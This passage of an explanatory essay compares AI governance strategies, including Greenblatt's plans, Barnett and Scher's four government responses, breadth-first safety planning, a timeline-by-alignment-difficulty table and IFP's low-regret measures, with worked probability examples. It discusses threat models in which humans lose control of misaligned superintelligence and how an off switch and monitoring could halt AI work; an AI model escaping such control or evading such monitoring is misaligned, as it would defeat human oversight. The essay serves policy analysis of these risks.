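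The campaign looks worse if it replaces a scenario less dangerous than Plan E. If that scenario carries a 40 percent risk, each percentage point of probability shifted to Plan A lowers the overall risk by only 0.33 points. The research would then have to lower the risk in Plans C and D by just over half a point to match the campaign.

These estimates are so close that a small change in any of them would reverse the answer, whereas in the earlier example an estimate would have to be off by a factor of six. It makes sense to treat the choice between Plan A and Plans C and D as roughly a tie, which people can settle by what they are good at. An engineer at a leading lab might well lower the risk under Plan C but have no influence on a treaty, while the opposite is true of a diplomat.

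Campaigning for Plan A can also help even if it fails, since it may persuade a company to follow Plan C instead of D. Governments that suddenly want to slow AI down will need a workable plan. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's ten-year plan argues that people should put most of their energy into preparing for such a shift in government attitudes, even though it is unlikely, because it is one of the main ways humanity could get lucky.

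But this advice is good only if preparation greatly improves the outcome when the change comes, because a 5 percent chance of being decisive is worth the same as a 50 percent chance of doing a tenth as much good.

Political will has also changed since Greenblatt wrote in October 2025. In July 2026, according to IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. These employees would have to carry out Plans C and D, but their request was closer to Plan A. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown two months later is evidence against growing political will. Probabilities from 2025 should therefore be revised, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

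The risk estimates are just as uncertain. Greenblatt's 75 percent for Plan E equals the full-speed risk in Gan's main example, but both numbers are judgments, so their agreement doesn't confirm either. If the risk under Plan E were 40 percent, moving ten points of probability from E to A would reduce overall risk by 3.3 points instead of 6.8.

### Four government responses

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort possible futures by how governments respond to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expect people to lose control of superintelligence by default if anyone builds it soon. The ratings in the table are theirs, and the second column summarizes what they say each response requires.

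| Response | What has to go right | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Major powers agree, and inspectors can find and monitor the chips | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The United States stays ahead, avoids war, controls its AI and doesn't abuse its power | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies control their AI while competing, and defences keep up with misuse | High | High | Medium | Medium |
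| Threat of sabotage | Countries can see one another's projects and disable them in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. An off switch is the equipment, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work worldwide. If they used it, the resulting halt could last for decades.

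MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls a global halt to AI development the only sufficient response. If a halt is politically impossible for now, MIRI recommends still building an "off switch", the ability to monitor AI development and halt it later, because countries can do that without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The monitoring would also help them stop terrorists from using AI.

The threat of sabotage works only if each project is secure enough to keep terrorists out but vulnerable enough that rival governments can see its progress and break in. MIRI adds that even if countries stopped competing for military advantage, they might still build uncontrollable systems to make money.

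Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail:

- China overtakes it.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- The project provokes a war.
- Progress runs into limits of hardware or software.
- The AI turns out to be misaligned.
- Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive advantage, for example because it can't overcome nuclear deterrence.
- Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government can't bring itself to use it.

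If the project had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, it would avoid all seven only 48 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, that would fall to 21 percent.

The halt looks better in the table partly because its ratings assume countries have already agreed to it. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of reaching agreement separately, as a drawback, but a strategist choosing where to put effort has to include it. If the United States and China had a 20 percent chance of reaching an agreement, that alone would be a bigger obstacle than all seven of the national project's possible failures combined, given a 90 percent chance of avoiding each.

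Barnett and Scher don't give probabilities for their four scenarios. They mainly recommend work on the off switch, and they mark which of their roughly 400 research questions matter in several scenarios. Better estimates of how much computing power a dangerous system needs and better protection for AI companies' research secrets would be useful in all four. Too much protection, though, could weaken the threat of sabotage.

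Some work for one scenario also makes it easier to switch to another. For example, if a national project merged the American labs, fewer developers would have to stop in a later halt.

### Backup plans that fail together

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans that work only if every step works. It takes Google's April 2025 safety plan as an example and lists eight conditions the plan depends on. They include AI improving without sudden jumps, tests revealing any dangerous abilities, and Google choosing to devote enough computing power to alignment. Even if each condition is probably true, all eight are much less likely to be true together.

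The essay's alternative is a set of overlapping plans, so that one still works when the assumptions behind another are false. Suppose three safety measures each have a 50 percent chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent.

Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a sudden jump in AI's abilities that defeats all three measures, and that each measure works five times out of six if there is no jump. Each still has a 50 percent chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to about 60 percent. A fourth measure with the same weakness would hardly help. Money would be better spent on something that works after a sudden jump, even if it is less reliable otherwise.

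Shared causes have the opposite effect when every step of a plan must work. In the same example, they raise the chance that all three measures work from 12.5 percent to about 35 percent. The 48 percent figure for the national project may therefore be too low. A country with a long lead would have less reason to rush its alignment work, so two of the conditions would tend to hold or fail together.

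Strategists can make a similar mistake by treating takeoff speed, the number of actors and the size of the lead as independent. If a fast takeoff and a large lead each have a 50 percent chance, multiplying the two gives a 25 percent chance of both. But a fast takeoff tends to turn small leads into large ones, so the true figure is probably higher.

### Choosing by timeline and difficulty

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) ask how the best strategy depends on how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align. They define transformative AI as AI that can fully replace a remote worker on any economically or scientifically relevant task.

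Strategists compare three approaches. In cooperative development, several developers work under national and international rules and use their AI to build defences before dangerous systems spread. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies take effective control of their AI labs and try to finish first. A global moratorium stops or slows work above a certain level of capability.

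| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods are enough | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate: methods that are still experimental are enough | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Stricter cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
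| Very hard: fundamentally new methods are needed, if any exist | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Martin and colleagues say that if alignment is very hard, further progress is a "suicide race" no matter who finishes first. They may favour a moratorium even when alignment is easy, if AI arrives too soon for the world to prepare for its misuse.

Anyone who expects transformative AI within five years needs only the first column. Their choice of strategy then depends mostly on how difficult alignment is, and different views on this probably explain much of the disagreement between MIRI and people who want the United States to race. Evidence about the difficulty of alignment could therefore change which strategy deserves support, so research that produces it is useful even to people who otherwise disagree.

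The table covers a narrower question than strategists face, because Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are possible and that a person starts out roughly indifferent between them. They consider that indifference unrealistic and think that, in practice, cooperative development would be the easiest to achieve and a moratorium the hardest.

Each box also describes the best choice for someone who already knows which box they are in. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that alignment has a 70 percent chance of being easy and a 30 percent chance of being very hard. Racing for strategic advantage carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 90 percent risk if it is very hard. A moratorium that holds leaves a 15 percent risk in both cases.

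Someone who plans for the more likely case will race, because racing then carries a 10 percent risk, compared with 15 percent for a moratorium that holds. But the average risk from racing is 34 percent, more than twice the risk from the moratorium. A fairly small chance of very hard alignment can therefore make such a moratorium the safer choice.

The moratorium might not hold, though, and Martin and colleagues warn that a failed one could be much worse than none. If it slowed the most careful developers most, they would lose their lead and have less time to build defences. If chips kept improving while research stopped, progress could also surge when the moratorium ended.

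If a failed moratorium would leave a 50 percent risk, trying for one is better than racing only if it has at least a 46 percent chance of holding. If a failed attempt left the risk no higher than racing would, any chance of success would be enough. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether to try for a moratorium because they disagree about how much risk a failed attempt would leave.

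Strategists who are unsure which scenario they are in can also prefer a strategy that they can abandon later. Martin and colleagues think governments could move from cooperative development to either a moratorium or a race for strategic advantage. For example, they could gradually tighten the rules of cooperative development until these amounted to a moratorium. Leaving a race would be far harder, because racing destroys the trust that the other two strategies need.

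This makes cooperative development a sensible default when there is time to learn, but in a short takeoff the evidence might arrive too late for anyone to switch.

### Measures that help in most scenarios

IFP tries to avoid betting on one scenario. In August 2026 it proposed 23 measures to prepare the United States for AI that automates AI research. It looked for measures that:

- focus on serious and irreversible harm
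- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- bring benefits even if the danger never appears
- don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It also wants companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and it proposes a project to build a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify. Other proposals would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled.

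Measures like these are often called low-regret, because people who adopt them won't be much worse off whatever happens. Strategists who choose measures this way don't have to invent an exact probability for each scenario. But the method can favour measures that help a little in every scenario over ones that help a lot in only a few, even when the second kind would lower risk more overall. For example, a measure that lowers risk by one point in every scenario lowers it by one point overall. A measure that lowers risk by 20 points in a scenario with a 10 percent chance, and does nothing in the others, lowers it by two points overall.

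A low-regret measure also has to be harmless in the scenarios where it doesn't help, and seven of IFP's 23 measures might do harm in those scenarios. These seven would extend the American lead by slowing China down and by providing more electricity and data centres in the United States.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large enough lead let the frontrunner pause alone, but a small one could start a race between countries that would otherwise have paused together. A policy that changes the lead can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how large the lead is at first and whether an agreement is possible.

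Barnett and Scher also note that shortages caused by chip controls could push Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods and lead China to build its own supply of chips. If China made its own chips, other countries would lose the chance to require that they carry monitoring devices, which a later agreement might need.

In Gan's model, a pause breaks down sooner when computing power grows faster, so building more data centres could also make an agreement to pause end earlier if China kept pace.

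IFP also suggests that if automated research becomes too dangerous, companies should move resources out of the riskiest work and into either serving customers or making further research safer. The choice matters because, in Gan's model, an early pause removes far more risk when the computing power goes to safety research than when it goes to customers.

IFP's work on verification has fewer of these drawbacks. Inspectors could use it to enforce a joint pause, and a government still racing could use some of the same methods to estimate its lead. The work would be wasted only if AI turned out to be fairly harmless or the technology wasn't ready in time. Governments that can't agree on a strategy could fund this work now and wait for better evidence before deciding whether to widen the lead.
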